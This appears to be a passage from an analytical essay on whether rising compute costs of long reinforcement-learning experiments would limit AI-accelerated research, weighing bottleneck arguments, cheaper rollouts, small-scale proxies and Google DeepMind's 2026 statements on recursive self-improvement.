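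Rising compute use per experiment would affect this calculation in two opposite ways. Suppose labor and total compute both triple, compute has a two-thirds weight and the elasticity is 1. Research effort then triples if each experiment needs the same compute as before, but grows only 19% if each needs four times as much. However, if compute per experiment was already rising, past progress came from fewer experiments than one would estimate from total compute, and each one must have been more productive. A model that includes the increase only in its forecast, and not in the historical data behind it, would then be too pessimistic.

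### If experiments become the bottleneck

The best argument that inference-heavy experiments tighten the limit is that their cost may be growing faster than research budgets. Ho and Whitfill estimate that OpenAI's compute spending grows about 3.7-fold a year. If the cost of an attempt at the longest tasks rises tenfold a year, a laboratory whose budget grew 3.7-fold and went entirely to such attempts could afford only 37% as many a year later. This is an extreme case, because laboratories also run many cheaper experiments.

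AI systems that do research also need chips. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months. Automating more research can therefore leave less compute for testing the resulting ideas, unless the laboratory buys more chips or diverts some from serving customers.

More labor can't shorten the wait for a result either. Ho and Whitfill point out that even an infinite number of excellent researchers couldn't make infinite progress in five minutes, because some experiments have to finish before others can start. Long episodes make this worse by limiting how many updates a synchronous run can make in a day.

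### If AI researchers cut the cost of rollouts

AI agents should be good at speeding up rollout generation, because a program can measure tokens per second and check that the output is unchanged. An agent can therefore try thousands of variations without waiting for human judgment. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help more with easily checked work, such as faster inference, than with new model designs, which cost more to verify. Past progress is also encouraging. *The Price of Progress* estimates that inference costs fall about threefold a year even without cheaper hardware.

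Some of these improvements can yield only limited savings. Olmo 3's generating machines already used 43% of their memory bandwidth in one benchmark, so using all of it would make them only 2.3 times as fast. Larger savings would have to come from smaller caches, fewer wasted rollouts or methods that learn more from each attempt, though better learning is much harder to verify than faster generation.

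Amdahl's law also limits the gains from faster generation, because other parts of an experiment, such as a slow tool or a test that has to run in real time, still take as long as before. Cunningham and colleagues show how this kind of limit could make an acceleration temporary.

This position is strongest for tasks of a fixed length. With a threefold improvement each year, rollout costs would fall quickly for last year's tasks, but the improvement wouldn't offset a tenfold annual increase in the cost of frontier attempts. To offset it, AI researchers would have to roughly triple the yearly rate of improvement, which is conceivable if they become as capable as the explosion models assume.

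### If small experiments are good enough

A laboratory may not need many full-length experiments. Forethought notes that the world can run fewer near-frontier experiments than it could ten years ago, because the largest training runs grew faster than the total supply of AI compute. If such experiments were essential, algorithmic progress should have slowed, but Davidson sees no sign that it did. Researchers presumably learned what they needed from smaller runs.

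Better proxies raise x in Whitfill and Wu's formula. A constant x changes neither their estimate nor the conditions for an explosion, but a rising x could offset rising costs. In the example where the number of experiments falls to three-quarters, x would have to rise by a third to compensate.

The saving from using a proxy depends on how many results still need confirmation. Suppose a team has ten ideas, and a proxy costs 1% of a full-length test. Testing all ten by proxy and confirming the best two at full length costs as much as 2.1 full-length tests, instead of 10. Even a free proxy would cut the cost only by a factor of five if the team still confirmed two ideas.

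Past pretraining research suggests that small experiments can be poor proxies for large ones. Josephson's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* describes a literature review and small tests by a University of Chicago team, which found that the largest algorithmic advances needed a lot of compute to develop and validate. Epoch AI also warns that innovations which work best at large scale create a compute bottleneck that earlier explosion models ignored. Small tests would underrate these innovations. This evidence is consistent with Davidson's observation about the past decade, because the experiments that researchers could run kept growing in absolute size, even as fewer could be run at frontier scale. With fixed hardware, that growth would have to come from better software.

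There is less evidence about reinforcement learning, and it is mixed. Fitted curves have predicted later results only up to about twice the compute used to fit them. Short trials can also lead researchers to choose the wrong method, because some choices that slow early learning improve later results.

The machine learning agents trained on tiny datasets showed that short tasks have some value as training material. Those results don't show whether the method that performs best on short tasks also performs best on long ones, which is what a proxy requires. The Olmo 3 team relied on a proxy when it reused its smaller model's task mixture for the larger model, but it had no full comparison to tell whether another mixture would have been better.

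### What Google DeepMind has reported

Google DeepMind's recent statements fit more than one of these positions. Decrypt reported in October 2026 that the company had seen no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, and that it credited the above-trend score of Gemini 4 Argon to more compute and organizational investment. In November its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build its successors, was a major factor in the company's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The company had released four Gemini 4 models in just over five weeks.

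The October statement is consistent with compute limiting progress, and the November remarks suggest that AI labor had begun to help. But neither isolates the effect of rollout costs from other changes. Alphabet planned to spend nearly $205 billion on infrastructure in 2026, so Google DeepMind's researchers weren't working with fixed hardware. The News International also cites the company's finding that about 88% of code changes still needed repeated human guidance or contributions, which could have slowed progress even if experiments were free.

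Experiments inside a laboratory could isolate the effect of costlier experiments. Ho and Whitfill suggest giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing how much they discover. Cunningham and colleagues propose varying labor as well, using AI labor as a cheaper substitute for people, or asking managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. To measure the effect of cost, a laboratory would also have to vary task length while holding compute and labor fixed.
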